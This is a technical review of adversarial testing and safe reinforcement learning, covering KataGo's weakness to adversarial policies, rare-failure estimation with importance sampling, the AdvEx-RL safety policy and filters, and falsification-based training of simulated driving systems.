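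The program has also become stronger at ordinary Go. KataGo's training site announced powerful new networks in March and April 2026. The site rates networks by their results against other KataGo networks. This measures general progress well but probably wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The 2022 network was the strongest of its day by this kind of measure, but the ring attack beat it in almost every game.

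KataGo has since released transformer networks too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights but does not mention tests against adversaries. Tseng's transformer also played strongly under normal conditions, and its weakness to rings became obvious only when the researchers trained an adversary against it.

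## Finding rare failures before an agent is deployed

The attacks on KataGo showed that it has weaknesses, but did not measure how often ordinary opponents would expose them. That frequency hardly matters for a program that may face a deliberate attacker. Most robots and cars face no such attacker, and their engineers need to know how often the agent will fail under normal conditions.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built an adversary solely to find rare failures in finished agents, not to train them. It could only choose the starting conditions of each trial, such as the shape of a race track, from those the agent might meet anyway. It couldn't push a robot or control an opponent.

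### What a clean test record proves

If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance that $n$ random trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This chance drops to about 5% when $pn = 3$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand failure-free trials rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and it takes about 300,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence.

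Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would then need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that its car is worth deploying.

Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, but rare failures are still hard to find. Uesato's group trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 trials. Random testing would have taken more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

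### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An adversary that learned only from the finished agent would have almost no failures to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training process can record those failures at no extra cost. The method has four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained, and whether the agent failed. Leave out the earliest episodes, when it failed very often.
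2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ that a given version of the agent fails from starting condition $x$.
3. Use the network to score a large number of possible starts for the finished agent. This costs very little compared with running a trial.
4. Run the finished agent only from starts chosen with the help of these scores.

The last step depends on the engineer's goal. To find a single failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random standing poses and ran the agent from the one with the highest score. They repeated this with a new draw until the agent failed. Drawing a new set each time gives some protection if the predictor is badly wrong about one start.

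In the driving test, a car drove alone around simulated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table shows the median expected number of trials to find one failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| | Random starts | Starts that caused failures in training | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No better than random | 5 (3–11) |
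| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid, the random search would take 77 hours on average. The predictor reduced this to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Replaying old failures is simpler than using the predictor, but an agent can learn to handle the exact starting conditions it failed under while keeping the underlying weakness. One humanoid no longer fell under any of the replayed conditions but still fell under others. KataGo's defences similarly stopped old attacks but not new variants. The predictor did better because it could identify new starting conditions that resembled the old failures.

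### From one failure to a failure rate

When an engineer tests a car on hand-picked tracks, they have to correct for how the tracks were picked to estimate the car's true crash rate, using a method called importance sampling. Without that correction, a crash on one of five tracks would be misread as a 20% crash rate.

Suppose 1% of a robot's starting poses are awkward, and the robot falls once in 100 trials from these poses and never from the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random trials would produce one fall on average, and quite often none. If the tester instead uses awkward poses in half of the 10,000 trials, the robot falls about 50 times. Awkward poses are 50 times as common in this test as in normal use, so the tester corrects for this by counting each fall as one-fiftieth of a fall. This gives the true rate of about one fall in 10,000 trials, but the estimate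 is now based on about 50 falls instead of one.

Uesato and colleagues do the same with predicted probabilities. They draw a start at random, keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and run the agent from the starts they keep. After $T$ trials, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}},$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large number of random starts, which the tester can calculate without running the agent. The square root gives the least variable estimate if the predictor is exactly right. If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the error cancels out. This helps because a network trained on weak agents will tend to predict too many failures.

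Estimating the failure rate took far more trials than finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure that contributes much to the total. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 trials for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000.

#### Why a game over reward gives no rate

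A failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs. In a zero-sum game over reward, the adversary picks the condition that lowers the agent's reward most, regardless of how often it occurs. Pinto's game, for example, did not specify how often a real robot would meet a given push. A low reward may also not be a failure, as with the drone's late parcels.

Rewarding the adversary for the agent's failures instead of the agent's low reward doesn't solve the problem. Uesato and colleagues show that if an adversary knew the failure probability of every start, it would find a failure fastest by running the worst start repeatedly. Its success rate would then be the agent's failure rate from that one start. This is an upper bound on the ordinary failure rate, but if the agent always fails from its worst start, the bound is 100% and the engineer learns nothing from it.

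### Picking the safest of 50 agents

Uesato's group also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, which gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the predictor, the group quickly identified the weaker versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable.

The agent's reliability went up and down during training, probably because falls had become too rare to influence learning much. The latest version was not the safest, so an engineer who deploys the latest version by default may miss a safer earlier one.

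Tests on physical robots allow far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies with up to 70% less testing than standard methods that fix the number of trials in advance. Measuring how far each robot got through its task distinguished the policies faster than recording only success or failure. This helps in comparing everyday performance, but partial progress may provide little information about rare accidents.

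Predictions of failure can also guide training. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to give walking robots more practice on the terrain and events most likely to cause failures, without changing the reward.

### When weaker agents fail in different places

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in the same situations as the finished one, only more often. This held well enough in both of Uesato's tests. The researchers had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving trials and 20 million humanoid trials, and the estimates would not have approached those rates so quickly if the predictor had missed a common kind of failure. But each agent was learning a single skill, and the predictor had data from late in the agent's training. KataGo's "gift" blunder had nothing to do with rings,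 so a predictor trained on its ring failures would probably have missed it.

Suppose another 1% of the robot's starting poses cause a fall once in 100 trials, but no earlier version fell from them. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. The predictor scores the new poses as nearly harmless, so the tester picks one only once in 100,000 trials. In 999 out of 1,000 tests of 10,000 trials each, the tester sees no fall from these poses and reports about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single fall counts as 1,000 falls, and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The estimates are correct on average, but an engineer who runs only one test will almost certainly get one that is too low.

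Nothing in the 999 results would look wrong. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns of such undetected underestimates and proposes estimating bounds on the failure probability instead.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two partial safeguards. Their humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running a random test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. The combined method then never needs more than twice as many trials as random testing, but it can still miss failures that the predictor overlooks and that are too rare for random testing to find.

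Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, examined a related assumption by reusing adversaries trained against earlier systems. When each system was an improved version of the last, reuse sometimes cut the adversary's training by half in a grid game and by more than a factor of ten in a driving task. In the driving task, the researchers simulated improvement by shrinking a blind spot that always pointed the same way, which makes the large reduction less surprising. When the grid-game systems failed in different ways, reusing adversaries could take longer than training new ones from scratch.

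Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on failure rates more directly in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They used a driver model as a stand-in for the car to work out which traffic would be dangerous. When the stand-in was more cautious than the car, the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one. When they combined cautious, normal and aggressive stand-ins, the estimate converged for all three simulated cars they tried, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than random sampling. An engineer who doesn't know how the final agent will fail can therefore reduce the risk of missing failures by using a varied set of weaker or different agents as stand-ins, though a failure that none of them shares would still go unnoticed.

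### A commercial truck and an open-source car

Uesato's adversary acts only at the start of a trial, but danger on a road can develop at any moment. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to add disturbances throughout a simulation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it to find the most likely ways for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to allow a near miss. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so it receives less reward for less likely disturbances. It also receives a large penalty if the simulation ends without a failure.

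Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary to find failures in a commercial truck's driving software. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs with the trained adversary.

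The 94.6% measures how good the adversary had become at causing collisions, not how often the truck fails. By the $3/n$ rule, the 2,000 clean runs show only that the truck's failure rate is probably below 0.15% for this one manoeuvre and the assumed sensor errors.

The adversary's collisions were also all similar. Corso, Du and colleagues had already noted in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the method tends to find similar failures repeatedly, and to find accidents nobody could have avoided. Warner and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. The other five were mistakes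 by the driving software, which are more useful to an engineer than hundreds of nearly identical collisions.

To estimate an actual crash rate, the tester has to know how likely each disturbance is and correct for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, did this for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. The other cars mostly behaved like human drivers. At critical moments, the simulator made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of Autoware. The correction, described in Part I of the same study, weights each run by the probability of the other cars' actions in normal traffic divided by their probability in the test.

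After about 3,500 laps of the test route, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate excludes any crashes caused by faulty perception. They also used a model of human driving as the stand-in for Autoware. A similar choice led to a wrong estimate in Yang's experiment when the stand-in was too cautious.

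Autoware crashed about three times in every thousand simulated miles, so random testing would have exposed the problem too. Importance sampling matters more for a car that may be as safe as a human driver, because showing that it is with random testing would take about a million miles without a crash.

The test also found a fault that Autoware's developers then fixed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the car running Autoware, the software tried to plan a new path and got stuck. A fixed list of test scenarios would probably have missed this fault.

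## Learning unsafe behaviour first in order to build a safety policy

Fixing a single fault, such as Autoware's at the roundabout, leaves an agent's other weaknesses in place. Rahman and colleagues try to protect an agent more generally by using what an adversary learns. Their method, AdvEx-RL (short for adversarial behaviour exclusion), trains three policies for the same robot. The task policy learns to reach a goal in the ordinary way, the adversary learns to make the robot crash, and the safety policy learns to behave unlike the adversary. After training, the task policy controls the robot until a safety filter flags its next action as too dangerous, and then the safety policy takes over.

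### Training a policy to crash

The adversary drives the robot's own body, so it isn't limited to small pushes or false observations. Rahman and colleagues train it with SAC to maximise, over the steps of an episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi_{\text{adv}}(\cdot\mid s_t))\right],$$

where $c$ is the cost of a safety violation, $H$ is the entropy of the adversary's policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. The bonus encourages the adversary to explore. The task reward doesn't appear in the formula, so one adversary can serve any number of tasks in the same environment.

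SAC also trains a critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$, which estimates the total future cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the adversary controls the robot from then on. The critic learns from deliberate crashes, whereas Uesato's failure predictor learns from the agent's own past failures. Training the critic takes many crashes, which for most robots means using a simulator.

### Moving away from the worst policy

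Rahman and colleagues first propose training the safety policy to maximise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the adversary, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{safe}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\right].$$

The divergence is large when the safety policy often takes actions that the adversary rarely takes. According to the paper's main theorem, increasing this divergence reduces the probability of a violation.

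A policy that differs from an unsafe adversary isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a robot is on a path with a cliff on each side, so that steering straight is safe but steering hard left or hard right sends it over the edge. If the adversary always steers left, steering right is just as different from the adversary as steering straight, but the robot still goes over the edge.

A perfectly trained adversary would avoid part of this problem. With an entropy bonus, its best policy gives equally dangerous actions equal probability, so it would go left and right equally often and rarely go straight. But SAC normally represents a policy as a single bell curve over actions, which can't peak at both left and right. For example, if hard left is −1, straight is 0 and hard right is 1, the adversary's curve might centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A safety policy with an equally wide curve would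 then have a divergence of 2 if it centred on straight and 8 if it centred on hard right, so maximising divergence would send the robot over the right-hand cliff.

The proof has a gap at the same place. One step treats expected cost as proportional to the negative of the divergence, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another step is an inequality that can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\text{cost}] \le K + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}}),$$

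where $K$ doesn't depend on the policy $\pi'$. This puts a ceiling on the expected cost, but the ceiling rises as the divergence grows. A policy close to an optimal adversary is certainly dangerous, but a policy far from it could be safe or dangerous in a different way.

#### Adding an estimate of the danger

Rahman and colleagues change the objective because they want the safety policy to bring the robot back to a safe state, as well as to differ from the adversary. The revised version subtracts an estimate of future cost:

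$$\max_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s) - Q_{\text{est}}(s,a)\right].$$

They train $Q_{\text{est}}$ to match $c(s) + \gamma Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the safety policy's next action. The estimate is high for actions that leave the robot where the adversary could easily crash it. (The formula printed in the paper gives $\log \pi_{\text{adv}}$ the opposite sign, which would reward copying the adversary. The text around it describes the version above, so this is presumably a misprint.)

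On the cliff path, the safety policy now incurs a penalty for steering right and little or none for steering straight. Steering right had an advantage of 6 in divergence, so the penalty for a fall must exceed 6 before the policy prefers to go straight. The formula has no separate weight for balancing divergence against the penalty, so that balance depends heavily on the penalty scale the engineer chooses.

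The safety policy also has to be trained in dangerous states, which it would rarely reach by itself. Rahman and colleagues therefore generate runs with the adversary, the task policy or random actions, and train the safety policy from the states those runs pass through.

Research on learning from recordings has run into a similar difficulty. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, train a policy to be as different as possible from recorded bad behaviour. Their training objective is neither convex nor concave, so a learner has no guarantee of reaching the best solution. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add recordings of good behaviour and minimise

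$$D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{good}}) - \alpha D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{bad}}),$$

where each $d$ describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that this objective is convex, with no false minima to get stuck in, if $\alpha$ is at most 1. The policy can then move away from the bad examples as long as its attraction to the good ones is at least as strong. AdvEx-RL has no good examples to stay close to, so the cost estimate has to do that job.

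### What the guarantee assumes

Even with a sound proof, the guarantee would depend on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the adversary is optimal and has explored the environment sufficiently, which nobody can check in practice for a neural network. If the adversary never discovered some way to crash, its critic will give that danger a low score, and neither the safety policy nor the filter will avoid it. Even a well-trained adversary can miss a whole category of failure, as the ring-capturing Go adversaries missed the "gift" attack.

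The other assumption is that the robot can always take some action that leads to a safe neighbouring state. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs roughly 50 metres to stop on a dry road. If it is 20 metres from a wall and has no room to steer, no safety policy can prevent a crash, even though the car hasn't yet broken a rule. A filter has to act before the car reaches such a state.

The assumption as written is also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the safe outcome to have a probability above zero. If the best available action were safe 99% of the time, a robot that needed 100 such actions in a row would stay safe through all of them only about 37% of the time.

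### When the safety policy takes over

At each step, the filter checks the task policy's proposed action $a$. The safety policy takes over if

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) > T_{\text{safety}}.$$

Rahman and colleagues choose the threshold $T_{\text{safety}}$ separately for each environment, using a sensitivity test.

This rule measures how much damage a hostile driver could do after the proposed action, even though the task policy is the one driving. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Ignoring the entropy bonus, an action scores $0.99^k$ if the adversary could cause a crash in $k$ steps. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter intervenes whenever the adversary could cause a crash within ten steps. In a narrow corridor, even a careful driver is always that close to a wall, so the filter would never leave the task policy in control there. Raising the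 threshold to 0.98 would let the task policy drive until a crash was two steps away, but a heavy robot may need more than two steps to stop.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) also uses separate task and safety policies, but its filter estimates the risk of a violation under the agent's own behaviour, with both policies combined. A robot that reliably drives straight through a corridor therefore gets a low risk score, which may be too low if someone interferes with the controls. Assuming hostile control when estimating risk is reasonable if an attacker could take over for several steps.

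Switching between policies can also trap the robot. The task policy steers it towards a dangerous place, the safety policy brings it back, and the cycle repeats. Rahman and colleagues note that this deadlock may be tolerable for an expensive robot that can wait for a human to rescue it. They searched 100,000 test episodes for repeated cycles, looking 20 steps ahead, and found none in their three navigation tasks.

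### Tests with altered actions

Those tasks, called Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2, came from the work on Recovery RL. In each, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting walls, obstacles or boundaries. Rahman and colleagues also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning. They compared AdvEx-RL with seven baselines: plain SAC, five methods that account for safety or risk when training the task policy, and Recovery RL.

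All the baselines were safe when nothing disturbed them. The researchers then replaced some of the agents' actions with either random actions or ones chosen by an adversary. The adversary's actions generally did more damage. In Navigation 1, the researchers also varied conditions such as air resistance ten times as much as in training. Averaged over 100 test episodes, AdvEx-RL beat every baseline, and its lowest safety score was above 75%. Recovery RL came second, particularly when they replaced many actions.

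The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, and an episode with no violation scores 100%. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the episodes were free of violations, since an agent that crashed three-quarters of the way through every episode would also score 75%. An operator would want to know the number of crashes, which can't be worked out from this score. Even a perfect record over 100 episodes would rule out only violation rates above about 3%.

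#### The missing comparison

Rahman and colleagues introduce their method by contrasting it with zero-sum adversarial training, but none of their seven baselines uses it. The experiments therefore can't show whether learning safety separately works better than learning the task against an adversary.

The adversarial action changes came from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), who used them both to attack agents and to train them. In one version of their zero-sum game, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. They prove that their algorithm approaches the value of the game's Nash equilibrium in problems small enough to list every state. With neural networks, the training made simulated robots more robust and also improved their performance when there was no disturbance.

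Tessler and colleagues trained their agents to maximise reward, so an agent trained their way might have done poorly on safety. An engineer could subtract a penalty for safety violations from the reward and run the same game. AdvEx-RL was not compared with an agent trained on that modified reward, so the results support it over several other safe-learning methods but not over co-training.

### Attacking an agent and patching it

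The same research group later used the AdvEx-RL adversary to debug trained agents. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph in which the points are groups of similar states and the links are actions. It finds the riskiest groups, then runs the agent again and forces it to take the adversary's actions in those states. Doing this to a SAC agent at half of the chosen states reduced its safety by about 72%.

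They then patched the agent without retraining it, by adding a filter and the AdvEx-RL safety policy. Under the same attack, the patched agent was safer than the others they tested, including agents using Recovery RL and SQRL, a method that trains for the task and safety together. Their filter measures risk under the task policy's behaviour instead of the adversary's, so it should interfere less when the task policy is careful.

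The test favoured the patch because the attacking adversary was the same one the safety policy had learned to avoid. A new adversary might do better, as new ones did in the humanoid and KataGo experiments. The patched agent also did well when the attack targeted every high-risk state, which suggests that the filter could still overrule the attacker's actions. An attacker that pushed the robot after the filter had decided would be harder to stop.

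Shefin's group also argue that separate policies are easier to understand, because an observer can see whether the task policy or the safety policy chose an action. The evidence is mixed. With the group's explanations, participants answered 81% of questions correctly for the agent with the AdvEx-RL patch and 72% for the SQRL agent. But when asked which of two agents was safer, 70% chose correctly with the AdvEx-RL patch and 83% with SQRL. Each figure comes from only 30 people.

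Another method uses an unsafe policy while the agent is still learning its task. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an auxiliary unsafe policy to mark dangerous behaviour. Each update to the main policy improves reward and safety and reduces its overlap with the unsafe policy. In Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the method had significantly fewer violations than seven baselines, with competitive task performance. Unlike AdvEx-RL, the method builds safety into task training, so an engineer can't simply attach the protection to a finished agent.

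### When separate learning costs nothing

AdvEx-RL trains its task policy without the filter and applies the filter only when the robot is running. Suppose the robot can reach its goal through a narrow passage in 10 steps or by a detour in 30. The task policy learns to use the passage. If the filter blocks the passage, the safety policy keeps turning the robot back and the task policy keeps steering it there again. If the filter had been active during training, the task policy would not have reached the goal through the passage and could have learned the detour.

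In 2026, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that training this way need not sacrifice any performance. They write the filter as a function $\phi(s,a)$ that returns the action the robot actually takes, and treat it as part of the environment:

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a) = P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

This is the same step that turned a game against a frozen victim into a one-player problem. An ordinary learning algorithm can work in the filtered environment without any information about the filter. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy is still available. The agent gains nothing by proposing an unsafe action, because the filter replaces it with a safe one. The best return in the filtered environment is therefore the best that any completely safe policy can achieve.

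The proof has several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists. It prevents every failure and intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment and the filter don't change over time, and rewards have a limit.
- The agent trains and runs with the same filter.

AdvEx-RL doesn't meet these conditions. Its task policy trains without the filter, and the filter can block actions after which a competent driver could easily stay safe. If the filter blocks a safe passage, even a task policy that trains with the filter will need 30 steps instead of 10.

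The methods differ mainly in which policy they assume is in control when they measure danger. *RECREG* (2026), for example, trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and lets the task policy act wherever that backup could keep the risk low.

| Method | Who is assumed to be in control after the proposed action | Does the task policy train with the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEx-RL (Rahman and colleagues) | An adversary trying to crash | No |
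| xSRL (Shefin and colleagues) | The task policy | No |
| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | The agent's own mix of task and recovery policies | Yes |
| *RECREG* | A backup policy trained for safety | Yes |
| Perfect filter (Oh and colleagues) | The safest possible policy | Yes |

Engineers can also build filters by solving a two-player game in which a disturbance tries to force a failure.

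When its filter replaces an action during training, Recovery RL records the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed. Otherwise, the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe action without learning what happens when it does.

Oh and colleagues tested their result with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. They could not build a perfect filter, so they built two approximate ones. One used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks.

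With both filters, the car earned at least as much reward as with the standard methods. When it had to circle quickly inside a walled square, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final reward, probably because the car wasted less time on driving that ended at the wall. But that filter needs an accurate simulator while the car is running. It also needs a state known to be safe, such as standing still, which isn't possible for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight.

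Learning may also be less stable than in the proof, which assumes an algorithm that is sure to converge. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a learner gradually diverged when a safety controller kept taking over abruptly. The researchers think the frequent switches made the training data jump between two kinds of behaviour, which was hard to fit with a neural network. They propose combining the learner's and the safety controller's policies more smoothly.

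## Driving systems trained against low reward or against broken rules

Rahman and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to zero-sum training but did not compare the two experimentally. Wang, Nair and Althoff had already made a similar comparison with simulated cars in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained the same agents with no adversary, with a zero-sum adversary, and with a search procedure that looked for safety rule violations, then counted how often each agent crashed.

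The two tasks are a braking assistant and a cruise control. In both, a neural network sets the acceleration of a car following another along a straight lane. The braking assistant loses a point if it hits the car ahead or drives backwards, and nothing else affects its reward. The cruise control also receives small penalties for following too closely and for driving more slowly than the car ahead. The lead car always starts far enough away for the follower to brake in time, so the adversary can't win by making a crash unavoidable, as the adversary that blocked the highway lane did.

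### Measuring the distance to a violation

Falsification is a search for starting conditions and inputs under which a system breaks a formally stated rule. Wang and colleagues used the rule that the car never collides or drives backwards. They wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at which times. Temporal logic can also express rules about sequences of events, such as a ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, which would be hard to turn into a reward for each time step.

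A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, so the falsifier scores each drive by how close it came to breaking the rule. Let $d_{\text{coll}}(t)$ be the car's distance from a collision at time $t$, and let $d_{\text{rev}}(t)$ be its distance from driving backwards. Both become negative when a violation occurs. "Always" and "and" each take the lowest value, so the score for the whole drive is

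$$\varepsilon = \min_t \,\min\left(d_{\text{coll}}(t),\, d_{\text{rev}}(t)\right).$$

If the gap never falls below 4 metres and the speed never falls below 2 metres per second, the score is 2. A score of 0.5 means the drive came closer to breaking the rule, and a score below zero means it broke the rule.

The search in this example also compares metres with metres per second, which are not comparable, so it would work on the speed even if the 4-metre gap were the greater danger. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by converting every distance into roughly the time a ship would need to reach a violation.

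To find low scores, Wang and colleagues used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a set of scenarios from a probability distribution. Each scenario gives the lead car a starting position, a starting speed and a series of accelerations.
2. Simulate the current policy in each scenario and compute its score.
3. Keep the few scenarios with the lowest scores and adjust the distribution to make similar ones more likely.
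4. Repeat until the distribution settles.

The search doesn't need access to the car's network. It also doesn't need its own reward function, which is one reason Wang's group preferred it to a neural adversary.

All the agents first trained for 200,000 steps without interference, because an adversary that started earlier slowed learning. The falsifier then ran after every ten training updates and supplied ten new scenarios. The simulator picked among these at random for further training. Each search started from scratch, so it targeted the current policy's weaknesses. The zero-sum adversary was a second neural network that controlled the lead car's acceleration and was trained with Pinto's turn-taking method.

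### Collisions in recorded and random traffic

For the tests, Wang and colleagues used HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highway traffic. The recordings were too short for a 20-second test, so each test used ten seconds of a lead car's accelerations, followed by the same accelerations in reverse order. In a second set of tests, the lead car accelerated at random. The table gives the share of 28,037 tests of each kind that ended in a collision, averaged over ten policies per method.

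| Trained with | Braking, recorded traffic | Braking, random traffic | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Zero-sum adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

In recorded traffic, braking policies trained without an adversary crashed about 1,290 times on average, compared with 760 times after zero-sum training and four times after training with the falsifier. A cruise-control policy with no collisions in 28,037 tests probably crashes less than once in 9,000 such drives, by the $3/n$ rule.

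The gap is large, but it was measured on one straight lane with one other car, whose driver never changes lanes. Wang's group used the learning algorithm's default settings for each method, and the zero-sum adversary might have done better with tuning. The published rates are also averages with no measure of spread, so a single zero-sum policy that crashed in 27% of tests could account for the whole 2.70%.

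The braking results also don't measure ordinary performance. A car that stops and never moves again gets a perfect score, so we can't tell whether the extra safety made ordinary driving worse. The cruise-control results are more reassuring because that reward penalises slow driving, and the falsifier-trained agents still earned slightly more reward than the others.

Wang's group did not train a new falsifier against the finished cars, arguing that an agent will inevitably score badly in scenarios designed to defeat it. The results therefore cover only ordinary and random traffic, and do not show how the cars would handle a new adversary. KataGo also had an excellent record against ordinary opponents before adversarial policies beat it.

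### Low reward doesn't explain the braking result

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the adversaries' different goals. A zero-sum adversary tries to lower the driving system's reward, but low reward does not necessarily mean danger, as the drone example shows. The falsifier instead searches until it finds a violation.

This explanation fits the cruise control well. The car loses about 0.008 points per time step when it follows at half the safe distance. Without discounting, it loses as much in five seconds of this as in a collision, which carries a one-point penalty and ends the episode. It loses the same amount by driving at half the lead car's speed for ten seconds, although a slow car in this simulator is in no danger. An adversary can therefore do well without causing a crash.

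Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same objection to zero-sum training and reward their adversary only for collisions. The adversary alters what a simulated car observes while the car turns left across oncoming traffic. Under the strongest attack, their agent completed 87% of its turns, compared with 68% for the best rival method. But the rival method also used an adversary that aimed for collisions, so the comparison provides no evidence on whether a zero-sum reward makes training less effective.

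The explanation fails for the braking assistant. The assistant's reward is −1 when the car breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the zero-sum adversary earns a point exactly when it causes a violation. Yet the falsifier had its most striking advantage here. Something other than a difference between low reward and rule-breaking must have caused that advantage, and the two adversaries differed in at least three other ways.

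One difference is that the falsifier's score is graded. It falls as the gap narrows, so a near miss scores differently from an uneventful drive. Once the car has learned to avoid most crashes, the zero-sum adversary receives zero almost every time, whether or not the car came close to crashing. Timbers and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their chess opponent. A yes-or-no reward can be enough while failures are common. Fan's adversary used one and reduced an ordinary agent's success rate from 100% to 1%.

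The search method may also matter. The falsifier started over each time and ran until it had found scenarios for the car's current policy, whereas the neural adversary was updated only once for every ten updates to the car's policy. The adversary may have settled on mostly one way of breaking the rule, which could explain why zero-sum training cut backward driving in recorded traffic from 0.34% of tests to 0.009% but reduced collisions by less than half.

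Finally, the falsifier chose where the lead car started, so it could start every scenario at the smallest permitted gap. In zero-sum training, the starting position was random, up to 40 metres beyond the safe distance.

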